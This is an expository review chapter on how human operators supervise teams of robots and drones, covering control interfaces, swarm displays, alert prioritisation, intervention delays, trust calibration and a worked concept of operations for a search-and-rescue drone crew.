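If different levels of control suit different moments, an interface that offers several should help. Patel and Pinciroli (2019) tested this in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, with 14 pairs of students and eight real robots that pushed two objects into place to build a simple structure. Each student held a tablet or phone that showed virtual copies of the objects and robots over the camera's view. Dragging an object's copy to a new position made a team of robots move the real object there. Dragging a robot's copy moved that robot, and the rest of its team paused until it arrived.

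Each pair of students worked under two arrangements. In the mixed one, both students could use every command and divided the work as they liked. In the restricted one, the first student could only drag objects, to bring them roughly into position, and the second could only move robots, to push the objects exactly into place.

Pairs took a median of 7.93 minutes with mixed control and 10.63 with restricted control. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), and the test statistic is the value that would result if 10 of the 14 pairs had been faster with mixed control. Twenty-five of the 28 students preferred mixed control. Under restricted control, the student who placed the objects made more gestures than the one who carried them in every pair, and the carriers tended to disengage from the task. Mixed control raised the carriers' workload, mostly because it gave them more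 to do.

The trial can't show that the mixture of commands caused any of this, because the restricted arrangement also imposed fixed roles. Patel and Pinciroli acknowledge that students with a free choice still mostly dragged objects for the rough move and robots for the fine one, so the forced roles were the main difference. Their result supports letting two operators help each other at least as much as it supports mixing levels. A practical problem also remains, because when both students commanded the same robot, it followed the latest order and the students had to resolve the conflict by talking.

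### Showing every robot or showing the group

A display with a symbol for each robot lets the operator find one that has stopped. With hundreds of robots, those symbols may hide what the group is doing. Julie Adams's research group compared this kind of display with one that represents each group as a whole, in a simulation where one operator supervised four groups of 200 drones. Like bees choosing a nest, each group had to find the best site within 500 metres, move there, and then choose again.

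The individual display showed all 800 drones, coloured by what they were doing. The group display showed each group as a box divided into quarters, one each for drones that were undecided, favouring a site, committed to one, or moving. A quarter brightened as more drones entered that state. Each site appeared as a smaller box, with a green half for its quality and a blue half for its support. Operators could open windows with exact numbers on either display.

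In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), operators answered 90 per cent of questions about the situation correctly with the group display, against 65 per cent with the individual display. With the group display, they also took 4.0 minutes per decision instead of 4.3 and chose the best site significantly more often. These figures are for drones that weighed up the sites themselves. When the drones left the decision to the operator, operators answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly with the group display and 68 per cent with the individual display.

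The comparison is weaker than those numbers make it look, because the two displays were tested in separate experiments at different universities, with 28 people using each. Those with the group display also completed a session with a third kind of drone behaviour, so some had more practice. The group display also did worse on some measures. Its users issued more orders to abandon a site or to move, and more often told a group to abandon the best site. Roundtree and colleagues conclude that no single combination of display and drone behaviour was best.

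The choice also depends on the question the operator has to answer. Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a swarm's future state from four kinds of display. Showing every robot and showing an ellipse around the swarm's centre both worked well, and people preferred the ellipse when the data link was poor. An ellipse may be enough for a swarm that closes its own gaps, but the valley's six drones each need a symbol because they are tasked individually.

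### How the group's own decisions change the job

Even a clear display leaves the operator with a lot to do if the drones choose badly. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) kept the group display and changed how the drones decided. In a "fast" model, drones returned from a site and recruited others to it, which unfairly favored nearby sites because their supporters returned sooner. A "corrected" model delayed reports from nearby sites and let supporters of distant ones recruit more often. In a third version, the drones explored, but the operator had to build support for a site and order the move.

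Operators could ask a group of drones to investigate a site, and ten undecided drones would then go to support it. They could also tell the group to abandon a site, or to decide on one that already had 30 per cent support. Difficult decisions were those in which the best site was far away.

| Who decided | Best site chosen | Best site chosen, difficult decisions | Minutes per decision | Operator requests per minute, per decision |
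|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast drones alone | 52% | 7% | 2.5 | – |
| Fast drones with operator | 79% | 56% | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Corrected drones alone | 75% | 64% | 4.8 | – |
| Corrected drones with operator | 88% | 81% | 4.0 | 0.66 |
| Operator, with drones that only explored | 93% | 88% | 5.3 | 1.33 |

Operators improved the results of both the fast and the corrected drones, but on difficult decisions the fast drones still did worse. Operators overrode a choice that was already gaining support 4.8 times per session with fast drones and 2.2 times with corrected drones. Leaving everything to the operator took longest and needed about twice as many requests. It was more accurate than using the corrected drones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants always used this version last, when they had had the most practice. Operators' awareness of the situation hardly differed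 between the three versions, so the extra accuracy came from better drone decisions and more intervention rather than better awareness.

### How much should a robot explain?

Agent transparency means showing what a robot is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A drone that has stopped might display "Holding. Branch ahead. Going round to the left in 20 seconds." In coactive design terms, this message supports observability and predictability, and a button to change the plan adds directability.

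Some evidence favours showing operators more information. Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitored a swarm on a convoy mission while planning a route for another robot. With a display of the swarm's status, they detected and recognised 99.9 per cent of its signals. However, the experiment tested whether people noticed signals, and they can notice a signal without knowing what to do about it. FleetScape's pilots used the planned paths to anticipate where the drones would go, and one wanted to see the schedule before take-off to know where to look.

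But additional information takes up space and attention. FleetScape draws a cloud of points over each building as the drones scan it. Several pilots used the cloud to judge progress, but one switched it off to reduce clutter and another confused it with the inspection waypoints. In Adams's experiments, when the drones themselves deliberated, people with the group display kept the window of numbers for their chosen site open for 31 per cent of the decision time, compared with 22 per cent for people with the individual display. Those windows covered part of the map. Roundtree and colleagues suggest printing the most useful number on the symbol.

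None of these experiments compared the same robot with and without its reasons, so they can't settle how much a single drone should explain. A cautious design would always show the drone's current action and next step, and add the reason when the drone asks for help, because the operator then needs it to choose an answer.

### Three interfaces

OFFSET's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and stood over a miniature of the town, or sand table. The commander used the left hand to move, turn and enlarge the town. Pointing at a vehicle with the right hand brought up a small badge with its type, battery, radio link, camera and current task, and a dashed outline if it was simulated. Vehicles carrying out the same tactic had the same shade. The mission plan appeared above the roofs as a tree of white discs, and each stage started only when the commander pressed a red button with a raised cover.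 A panel on the commander's left listed the tactics under way, and one on the right listed hazards. The view never jumped far by itself, which reduced motion sickness.

The two commanders used no other interface for comparison, so the field results can't show how much the sand table itself helped them.

FleetScape also uses a sand table, but its pilots can still see the room around them. Most pilots placed a flat map on the left, the miniature city in front with the camera picture above it, and a text board of drone states and alerts on the right. The selected drone appears in detail and the others as simple rings. An early version automatically centred, turned, enlarged and followed the selected drone. Pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom.

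The six pilots in the main study liked the interface, rating their intention to use it at 6 out of 7. They had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded areas and used the text board instead. Their scores for understanding mission progress dropped from 0.85 with five drones to 0.58 with 15. Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 from times in the simulator but treat five to ten drones as the practical range. One licensed pilot was more conservative, saying "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". Again, the study didn't compare the interface with another, so it is better evidence about fleet size than about the value of the sand table.

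The MOSAIC operator works without a headset, at six screens in two rows. The upper row shows one robot's controls and camera view, a shared three-dimensional map, and a second robot's thermal image. The lower row shows a diagram of a robot's current decision steps, the steering controls, and a third robot's camera view. The operator places markers on the map, such as "explore here" or "measure this rock". Each robot scores the markers by distance and its own abilities, then claims one. At a separate touchscreen, a geologist picks the exact point to measure, and the operator adjusts the arm to reach it.

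In the quarry, the robots completed 14 of 17 measurements. Water damage to one of the five robots had left the team without automatic rock detection. The other four worked without steering or troubleshooting for 86 per cent of their combined working time, yet the operator was busy for 78 per cent of the mission. Steering took 31 per cent of the operator's time, monitoring 27 and troubleshooting 20. Four robots that each need a person for 14 per cent of the time would together take up more than half of one person's time, so a high autonomy figure for each robot doesn't guarantee an easy job for the operator. Because this was one operator on one mission, it can't show whether six screens suit the work better than a headset.

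### Which robot should ask first?

Oberacker and colleagues noticed that their operator spent effort working out which open task mattered most. They recommend a task queue that the software keeps in order of importance, though they have not tested one. Xu and colleagues propose ranking alerts by urgency and impact, so that a drone with both a low battery and no satellite position comes before a drone with only one of those problems.

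Suppose three calls reach the valley operator almost together, in this order:

1. A possible hiker, 15 seconds to check, while the drone hovers with plenty of battery.
2. A drone stuck behind a tree, 20 seconds to reroute, also hovering safely.
3. A drone drifting towards a power line, 20 seconds to fix, 50 seconds from contact.

If the operator takes the jobs in order of arrival, the third ends after 55 seconds, five seconds too late. The total work is the same if the operator deals with the drifting drone first, but that drone is then safe after 20 seconds, the possible hiker is checked by 35 seconds, and the stuck drone is moving by 55.

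When no deadline is close, a common scheduling rule is to divide the harm done by each second of delay by the time the call takes to handle, and start with the call that scores highest. The crew has to set the values for harm, and a possible hiker should presumably count for far more than a hovering drone. A low-ranked call should also move up the queue as it waits, or a steady stream of urgent calls could leave a drone stuck until dark.

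A robot should enter the operator's queue only if the operator can help. One of the FleetScape pilots wanted the system to report only complex errors. A drone that can fly around a branch should do so and log the detour. If smoke stops all six drones, the operator needs one smoke alert that lists all of them.

The queue should normally suggest the next job without interrupting the current one. In Gao's study, operators took longer to mark victims when software forced them to switch robots. Interruptions are not always so disruptive, however. In two of the combinations that Roundtree and colleagues studied, operators who had to answer a question in the middle of an action went back and finished the action 99 per cent of the time. A brief alert that keeps the operator's place on the screen is probably tolerable, and a drone near a power line justifies a more forceful one.

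### Giving orders in ordinary language

Somebody has to prepare plays in advance. With language models, the software behind chatbots, a rescuer could instead say "search the gully below the hut with three drones" and have the mission built automatically. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) does this for one to five drones. Its 255 simulated missions cover four types of incident and three models. It also offers a simple rule for how mission time changes with the number of drones, which would help an operator decide how many to send. No people took part, so its benefits for operators are untested.

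A more demanding approach is to let the model fly the drone from its camera pictures. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) reports real flights, from which these failure rates follow:

| Model | Approach an object | Search | Track | Search, then track | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
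| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, with extra training for the task | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 45% |

Each cell is based on five flights, so a single flight changes it by 20 percentage points. Simulation was a poor guide to the real flights, since Gemini and Claude failed less often in simulation (36 and 54 per cent) and the specially trained model failed more often (69 per cent). The failure rates also don't separate misreading an order from losing sight of a moving target or reaching the limits of the hardware. They therefore don't show how often the software would send a drone to the wrong gully, which is what a crew whose autopilots already fly well needs to know.

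Requiring the user to confirm commands is the obvious safeguard against wrong ones. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026), a model turns the user's words into lines of code, and the simulated drone receives them only after the user confirms. The tests score the generated commands on syntax, format and effect, but they don't measure whether users would notice a wrong command. A rescuer who can't read code would be approving it without being able to check it.

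Repeating the order back on the map would be better. For the gully, the display could outline the area and draw three numbered routes, with the height and expected finishing time beside them. The rescuer could then see that the software had picked the gully above the hut. An order to stop should take effect without confirmation, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a late one.

Speed matters too. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with drone or robot experience judged clips of drones carrying out tasks and preferred its language-model system to the alternatives, but delays on long, complex tasks weakened that preference. Waiting for an answer with five other drones in the air is also much harder than watching a clip.

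Oberacker and colleagues rejected language models for coordinating their robots because they depend on a continuous link to outside computers. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) avoids this by putting a very small neural network on each robot, which lets the team carry out a natural-language command together without a central computer. Its simulations and real-robot experiments suggest that the need for a connection is less of an obstacle, but a crew would still need to check that the robots had understood the command.

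### A worked specification: a drone loses its position

Suppose drone 4 flies under thick trees in the valley and its satellite position becomes unreliable. The timings and distances below are invented, and a real crew would set them from test flights.

| Time after the alert | What the drone does | What appears | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops and holds as still as it can, using its downward camera and height sensor | A tone. The drone's symbol turns hollow inside a circle of 5 metres' radius, which grows by half a metre a second. Text: "Drone 4: no position. Holding. Climbs in 30 s. Battery 9 min." | Steer by camera, climb now, land, or hold for another 30 s |
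| 15 s | Keeps holding | The alert also appears on the search leader's screen. Whoever opens it first takes the drone, and the other screen shows who has it | The same |
| 30 s | Climbs to a height approved before the flight, unless the circle touches a power line | The circle reaches 20 metres. A countdown to landing starts | The same |
| 60 s | Lands, pausing if its camera detects a person below | The circle, now 35 metres, marks where to look for the drone. The last picture stays on screen | Stop the landing and steer |
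| Whenever the position returns | Goes back to the last point where its position was good | The circle disappears. The strip flown since that point shows as unsearched | Resume the search, or give the patch to another drone |

The hollow symbol and growing circle show the operator that the dot's position on the map is unreliable. During simulated position losses, FleetScape's pilots similarly used the miniature drone for a rough location and the camera for precise flying. One pilot would steer the drone to a more open space and switch the automatic mission back on. Choosing any of the four answers cancels the countdown for drone 4 only, and the other five drones keep searching.

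The timings follow from the queue. With six drones, the operator is busy when 64 per cent of calls arrive. Even at the front of the queue, an alert that arrives then has to wait for the current job to finish, which takes another 20 seconds on average. Across all these alerts, the average wait is 13 seconds, compared with 23 for ordinary calls. About 30 per cent would still wait more than 15 seconds, so the leader's screen shows them too. If the leader is also busy, about 14 per cent would go unanswered for more than 30 seconds. This is often enough that the drone's automatic response has to be safe without an answer.

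Interference could also cause all six drones to lose their position fixes at once. The operator should then see one alert with a single set of choices for the group. Each drone needs its own approved height to climb to, because otherwise all six would rise to the same level and drift there without a position fix.

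## Keeping the operator able to notice trouble and intervene

When drone 4 loses its position, an alert appears at once. To intervene, an operator must notice the alert, understand what is wrong, decide what to do, act, and return the drone to its automatic search. As autonomy improves, interventions become rarer, and people who seldom intervene tend to be slower to notice and understand trouble.

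### How long an intervention takes

Remote operators of self-driving cars go through much the same steps. According to experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the car notifies an operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the scene, and either drives the car remotely or gives it advice. After handing control back, the operator watches the car drive itself before disconnecting. This is sensible because the same obstacle may stop the car again a few metres on.

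Measured times usually cover only part of this sequence. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, timed how quickly operators dealt with pictures from search robots. In letters to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), Waymo and other companies described how people help their driverless vehicles. Together with two experiments from earlier sections, they give a rough idea of the range:

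| Case | Interval | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated attack drones (Cummings and Mitchell) | From a problem arising to the operator noticing it | 264 s |
| The same drones | Dealing with the problem | 82 s |
| Simulated search robots, fixed crews (Gao and colleagues) | From a victim appearing on camera to a mark on the map | 103 s |
| Real search robots (Robinson and colleagues) | From a robot detecting an object to the operator looking at the picture | 103 s |
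| The same robots | From looking at the picture to reporting the object | 101 s |
| Waymo's robotaxis | From the car's request to advice | "a matter of seconds" |

Waymo's agents are quick partly because the car detects the problem and sends them a specific question. In the other cases, people had to find the problem themselves or deal with it alongside other jobs. None of these sources gives a separate time for the hand-back.

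Research on drivers uses a narrower measure, takeover time, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the road ahead, so a short takeover time is weak evidence of a good takeover. Similarly, the valley operator might press "hold" within two seconds and then need a minute to work out why the drone stopped.

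Delay in the radio link matters less when a person only advises the car than when they drive it remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compared average one-way delays of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds at different companies and warned that old information could make advice dangerous. That is a serious concern for remote driving, but when a stopped car waits several seconds for an answer, the person takes much longer to respond than the signal takes to travel.

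A quick answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, and his office cites this case as a reason to doubt that. The car had little basis for rejecting the answer because it had asked about something it was unsure of. Similarly, a drone can reject a command to fly into a tree that its sensors detect, but it cannot correct an operator who mistakes a hiker for a boulder.

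### Why high autonomy makes people slower

Operators notice trouble later when their vigilance drops. According to Bainbridge, people can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only half an hour, and reliable robots produce that kind of display. Some failures also give no direct sign. One of Robinson's operators learned that a motor had failed only when they returned to that robot and saw that it had not moved.

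Overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies, makes such failures last longer. An operator who looks at each drone every 30 seconds will find a silent failure after 15 seconds on average. If the drones seem so dependable that the operator looks only every four minutes, the average rises to two minutes. Overtrust can also delay understanding, because an operator who sees a stationary drone may assume it will soon recover on its own.

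Loss of practice mostly affects how well operators understand a problem and act on it. Suppose that a drone loses track of its position once in 100 flying hours, and that the rescue service flies six drones for two hours each per week. The crew will see the problem about every eight weeks. If three operators take turns, each will handle it about twice a year. If engineers make the drones ten times as reliable, each operator will handle it once in about five years.

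Waymo avoids the vigilance problem by not asking its agents to watch. When a car sends a question, an available agent answers it and returns to a pool to wait for a question from any car. The car must detect when it needs help, since nobody is watching for the failures it misses. The agent also has no memory of the trip, and one who has never seen the street must build awareness of the situation from scratch. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers taking over from automation, describes how even a driver already in the car must regain awareness and interpret the request before taking the controls again.

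### Search missions with and without an operator

Robinson and colleagues tested what an operator adds, using robots that an Australian team had developed for DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest in searching tunnels and caves that ended in 2021. Twelve of the study's 16 missions compared working with and without an operator. The other four were hour-long cave runs in which an operator was always available. Across those four hours, the operators steered robots for less than nine minutes in total, mainly to send them somewhere new. The researchers therefore wondered whether the robots needed directing at all.

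The 12 comparison missions lasted 30 minutes each, on an outdoor course with tunnels, ramps and dead ends. Three or four ground robots looked for 16 objects, including ropes, drills and a mannequin standing in for a survivor. Two operators, who had each done about 100 runs, took turns. Each first directed a team, then watched the robots search the same course on their own. Even in these autonomous runs, the operator checked the robots' pictures before reporting an object, because the recognition software raised many false alarms.

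With an operator directing them, the robots found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues give 81 for the autonomous runs, but their log shows 79 within the time limit and two reported just after it. Using the 79, the pairs of missions compare as follows:

| Course and operator | Objects found with operator directing | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
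| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

Seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair, in which the robots alone could not get past a narrow gap but the team with an operator could. In three pairs, the operator made no difference to the score. An operator may therefore be useful mostly for rescuing the occasional mission that would otherwise go badly, a benefit that is hard to see in an average over many missions.

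Operators also sent robots to promising areas sooner and kept them away from terrain where they might fall. Teams with an operator directing covered 11 per cent more ground than those without, and found their first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds. They had two emergency stops for safety and the other teams had three, too few to show a difference.

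Operators had less time to look at the robots' pictures when they were also directing the robots. On average, they took 35 seconds longer to look at a detection and another 70 seconds longer to report it. A survivor would therefore wait about 105 seconds longer, although Robinson and colleagues describe the delay as 30 to 70 seconds. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator looked at the picture after almost 11 minutes and reported it after nearly 14. In the matching autonomous run, a robot took over four minutes to detect the mannequin, yet the report went in after less than eight.

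These delays may overstate how much directing robots slows operators down. The operators were not trying to report quickly, since the contest rewarded accuracy and limited the number of reports. They had also recently seen the same objects in the same places when they checked the autonomous runs, which probably made checking easier. But the two jobs clearly conflict. One operator said of manual driving, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". A crew with a separate image reviewer, like the one in the valley, should avoid much of this delay.

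The study had only two operators, both experts working on a familiar site, so it cannot show what an ordinary rescuer would add. The robots' abilities are also several years out of date.

### How experience changes an intervention

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) used a simulator based on the same robots to study less experienced people. They showed 27 people recordings of one robot exploring four tunnels. In three, the robot eventually got stuck. In the fourth, it ignored a short new tunnel and turned into a long one it had already explored. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, which stopped the recording. The researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

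The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot stopping near a wall. Experts waited longer to see whether the robot would recover, then placed waypoints that led it away from the trouble. The area the robot covered with novices' help did not differ significantly from the area it covered alone. With help from intermediates or experts, it did better overall than it did alone. But in the tunnel where the robot ignored new ground, it did better without help, and only a few people noticed its mistake.

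Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, close to the experts' 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. Eight people's ratings were missing, but the pattern suggests that an operator's confidence is a poor basis for deciding who may take control.

The differences between groups are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because there were only five experts and the analysis appears to treat each person's four tunnels as results from four different people. Participants could also intervene only once per tunnel, so an early attempt used up their only chance. In a real search, a novice who nudges the robot too soon can try again, although this leaves less time for the other robots. The study does support teaching novices how long a robot normally takes to recover, which they cannot learn from a manual on the controls.

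### When the number of robots changes

The number of robots an operator supervises may change during a mission as drones fail, land or join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether workload depends on changes in this number as well as the current number in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They recruited 34 people online for two studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a screen. One drone disappeared between two and four seconds into each clip. Participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

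In the first study, 16 people watched groups of four to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the group grew by two, shrank by two or stayed the same. The other 18 people watched groups of eight to 24, with changes of up to 16 drones. For each group size, the researchers compared ratings after a change with ratings after a clip of the same size:

| Change from the previous clip | Reported workload | Accuracy |
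|---|---|---|
| 2 fewer | Same or higher | Little effect |
| 2 more | Same or lower | Little effect |
| 4 fewer | Tended to be higher, but less consistently | No clear pattern |
| 4 more | Same or lower | No clear pattern |
| 8 fewer | Difference largely gone | Better |
| 8 more | Difference largely gone | Worse |
| 12 fewer or more | Difference gone | Similar pattern to a change of 8 |

Hunt and colleagues call the raised rating after a small reduction "workload residue", a burden left over from the larger group. They believe that a large jump startles people into a mental reset, which removes the residue. Participants did describe large increases as stressful. But they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, and Hunt and colleagues proposed the reset only after it moved closer instead.

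A simpler explanation may be that people who rate one clip after another stay near their last answer unless something has obviously changed. Someone who has just rated a clip with 12 drones a 5 might do the same for one with 10, but would notice the difference if the next clip had only 4. That would produce the same pattern without any lingering mental effort. The paper reports averages and standard errors but no significance tests, so the small differences may also be partly chance.

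The clips can show how well people track many moving objects and how one short burst of watching affects the rating of the next, but not how attention fades over an hour. Participants also did not have to reassign a missing drone's work, which could raise the workload just as the fleet shrinks. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

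The advice to add robots gradually is easy to follow. The suggestion to "shock" the operator with large changes is harder to accept, because accuracy dropped after large increases. For an overloaded valley operator, bringing several drones home seems safer than bringing one, but mainly because that removes more work.

### Matching trust to reliability

Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust in a system matches the system's reliability. Too little trust leads operators to intervene needlessly, which can do damage. One of Robinson's operators recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators took over because they doubted the autonomy, then rolled the robots and broke hardware.

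An operator can trust a robot the right amount on average and still misjudge each situation. Suppose a drone gets through all ten of the wide gaps it meets but only two of the ten narrow ones. An operator who expects it to get through six of each correctly predicts the total of 12, but will waste time watching the wide gaps and be unprepared when it fails at the narrow ones. Designers therefore need to teach operators where a robot fails as well as how often.

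One training method is to let people watch the robots work without intervening. Both of Robinson's operators reported more trust afterwards, and one recommended the exercise for newcomers. But they had mostly watched successful runs, which would raise trust whether or not the robots were reliable. Training should therefore include the narrow gap that made the robots lose half their objects. What people read about a robot beforehand can also change how much they trust it, so a briefing should describe the robot's failures.

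The robot can also display its confidence. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Conlon and colleagues (2022) in which novices ignored such displays. A figure of 60 per cent is hard to use unless the operator knows what to do differently at 60 than at 90. A message such as "Gap is 10 centimetres wider than the drone; three of the last ten attempts failed" gives the operator something to check against the picture. The message must be accurate, so somebody has to keep records of the attempts and restart them when the software changes.

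### Estimating the operator's state

Operators may slow down when they are bored or overloaded, and software might detect these states and adjust the robots' behaviour. Such a system usually first records a person's normal signals, such as eye movements, heart rate or brain activity. It then compares short stretches of new data with examples labelled "overloaded" or "normal" and estimates which they resemble. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software might delay minor alerts, hand a drone to a colleague or make the robots do more alone.

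Hunt and colleagues note that researchers have tried such signals with swarms. But when overload is rare, even a detector that is accurate in the laboratory may not provide a useful alarm. The OFFSET commanders' estimates showed overload 3.1 per cent of the time. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of overloaded moments and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of normal ones. In 1,000 readings, it would correctly flag 28 of the 31 overloaded moments and wrongly flag 97 normal ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. With a reading every five seconds, it would raise about 70 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several high readings in a row would remove many of them but also delay help.

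The labels are another weakness, because researchers often label data by how hard they made the task or how people rated it afterwards. The software may then learn to recognise a hard task, which the crew could do without sensors. It may also work less well on people whose data it has not seen. *When Context Dominates* treats takeover performance as depending on the task's demands, how people divide their attention, and their awareness of the situation. An operator's heart could beat just as fast when they are handling an emergency well as when they are confused.

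A wrong estimate can make the operator's job harder. If the software takes a drone away from someone who was coping, it creates a needless handover. Frequent switching also makes mode errors more likely. A more cautious design would use the estimate to prompt a suggestion, such as "Pass drones 5 and 6 to the search leader?", and automate only changes that do little harm, such as delaying a battery reminder.

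Measures of the work itself can often show workload just as well. In the NASA study, rerouting measures best predicted the effort that delivery-drone pilots reported. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, it brings in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of cars available. A valley crew could track how long its oldest unanswered alert has been waiting.

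Operators who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide fatigue or defeat the sensor, so an employer that wants honest warnings should keep them separate from discipline. In its letter, Tesla describes software that detects inattention and states that drowsy operators are immediately removed from duty and may be dismissed, although those who report fatigue need not continue. Aurora promises in its letter not to retaliate against operators who report fatigue.

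### When a robot should ask and when it should wait

Most of Jiang's participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Experienced participants were more willing to step in unasked. An interface can support both by having the robot ask for help and letting operators intervene at any time.

A robot can save time by trying to solve a problem before asking for help, even if it may fail. Suppose a valley drone has a 70 per cent chance of getting round a branch within 10 seconds. If it asks immediately, it waits 23 seconds on average with six drones in the crew, then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. If it tries first, it needs the operator only 30 per cent of the time, and its average delay falls from 43 seconds to about 23. The drone could save still more time by asking and trying at once, then cancelling the request if it succeeds. Waymo's cars do something similar,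 and the company says the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before an agent answers.

Early requests for help add little work on an ordinary day but can overwhelm people when many robots have the same problem. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco that December. The cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that a surge of requests created a backlog that delayed answers. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

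Designers can prepare for this by separating requests that a robot needs answered from those that only add reassurance. As the queue grows, robots should stop sending the optional ones. Grouping questions that several robots share, as with the valley's single smoke alert, would also help.

If nobody answers, the robot needs a safe state to wait in. Aurora's trucks, for example, are designed to pull off the freeway. But a state that is safe for one robot may not be safe for many. During the power cut, stopped robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and the Stanford commentary points out that staff may have to free particular cars first. A hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs low. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that humanoid robots must keep actively balancing even when they lose contact. Designers should therefore work out how long each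 safe state lasts and what happens if every robot enters it together.

### Keeping operators in practice

Reliable robots fail too rarely for operators to learn from real failures alone, so crews have to schedule practice. Waymo, for example, retrains and recertifies its remote staff every six months, and its training includes simulations built from recorded events. The company has not published evidence of how much skill people keep between sessions, so the six-month interval can't be treated as tested.

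For the valley crew, a useful drill would replay a real flight and stop it just before something went wrong. The operator would say what the drone was about to do and whether it needed help, which tests both awareness and trust. Some replays should contain no failure, or operators will learn to intervene every time. Operators also need to practise taking manual control of a drone that is already in an awkward position, since it will be in one when they have to take over.

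The crew should time each step separately. If operators are slow to notice an alert, a better alarm may help. A louder alarm won't help operators who notice at once but take 40 seconds to understand the situation, and the drone that climbs 30 seconds after losing its position will usually have left before they decide what to do. In that case, the crew could train more, fly fewer drones, or lengthen the hold before the climb if the drone can drift that long without hitting anything.

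## Writing the concept of operations

If a drone in the valley loses its position, it holds for 30 seconds and then climbs. That rule works only if engineers have built it into the software and everyone in the crew knows it before take-off, so they write it down in the concept of operations. A good entry is specific enough for somebody to tell afterwards whether the crew followed it. An example is "If nobody acknowledges an alert within 60 seconds, no more drones take off", which also requires engineers to build an acknowledgement button and a lock on launches. "The operator will remain in control at all times" is too vague to check.

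### What the document has to settle

For the valley crew of drone operator, image reviewer, search leader and field hand, the main entries might look like this:

| To settle | Rule | Drones must | Interface must | Crew must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and phases | Launch, search, check finds, return; all down by dark | Reject orders that don't fit the phase | Show each drone's phase and time left | Stagger the launches |
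| Who may order what | Leader sets areas; operator commands drones | Obey only the person holding them | Show who holds each drone | Train the leader on the controls |
| Decisions reserved for a person | Is it a hiker? May a drone go below the treetops? | Stop and wait at those points | Show the picture with the question | Keep somebody free to answer |
| Transfer of control | The giver keeps the drone until the receiver accepts | Continue their task meanwhile | Summarise position, task and problem | Allow time for handovers |
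| Lost communications | Wait, then return by an approved route | Fly home without a link | Show where the drone should be | Keep a landing spot clear |
| Robot failure | Land; another drone takes the patch | Detect their own faults | Mark the last position and unsearched ground | Send somebody to fetch it |
| Overloaded or absent operator | Alerts reach the leader after 15 s; if one of the three at the screens leaves, three drones come home | Return on one group order | Show the age of the oldest alert | Keep the leader in reserve |
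| Stopping | High wind, a helicopter nearby, or two drones lost | Obey a stop at once | Accept it without confirmation | Let anyone call it |

Reserving a decision for a person adds calls to the operator's queue, even if it seems cautious. If each of the six drones needs approval to drop below the treetops every four minutes, and each approval takes 10 seconds, the operator would spend 25 per cent of each hour on 90 approvals. That would raise the operator's busy time from 74 to 99 per cent, so the crew would need another person or fewer drones.

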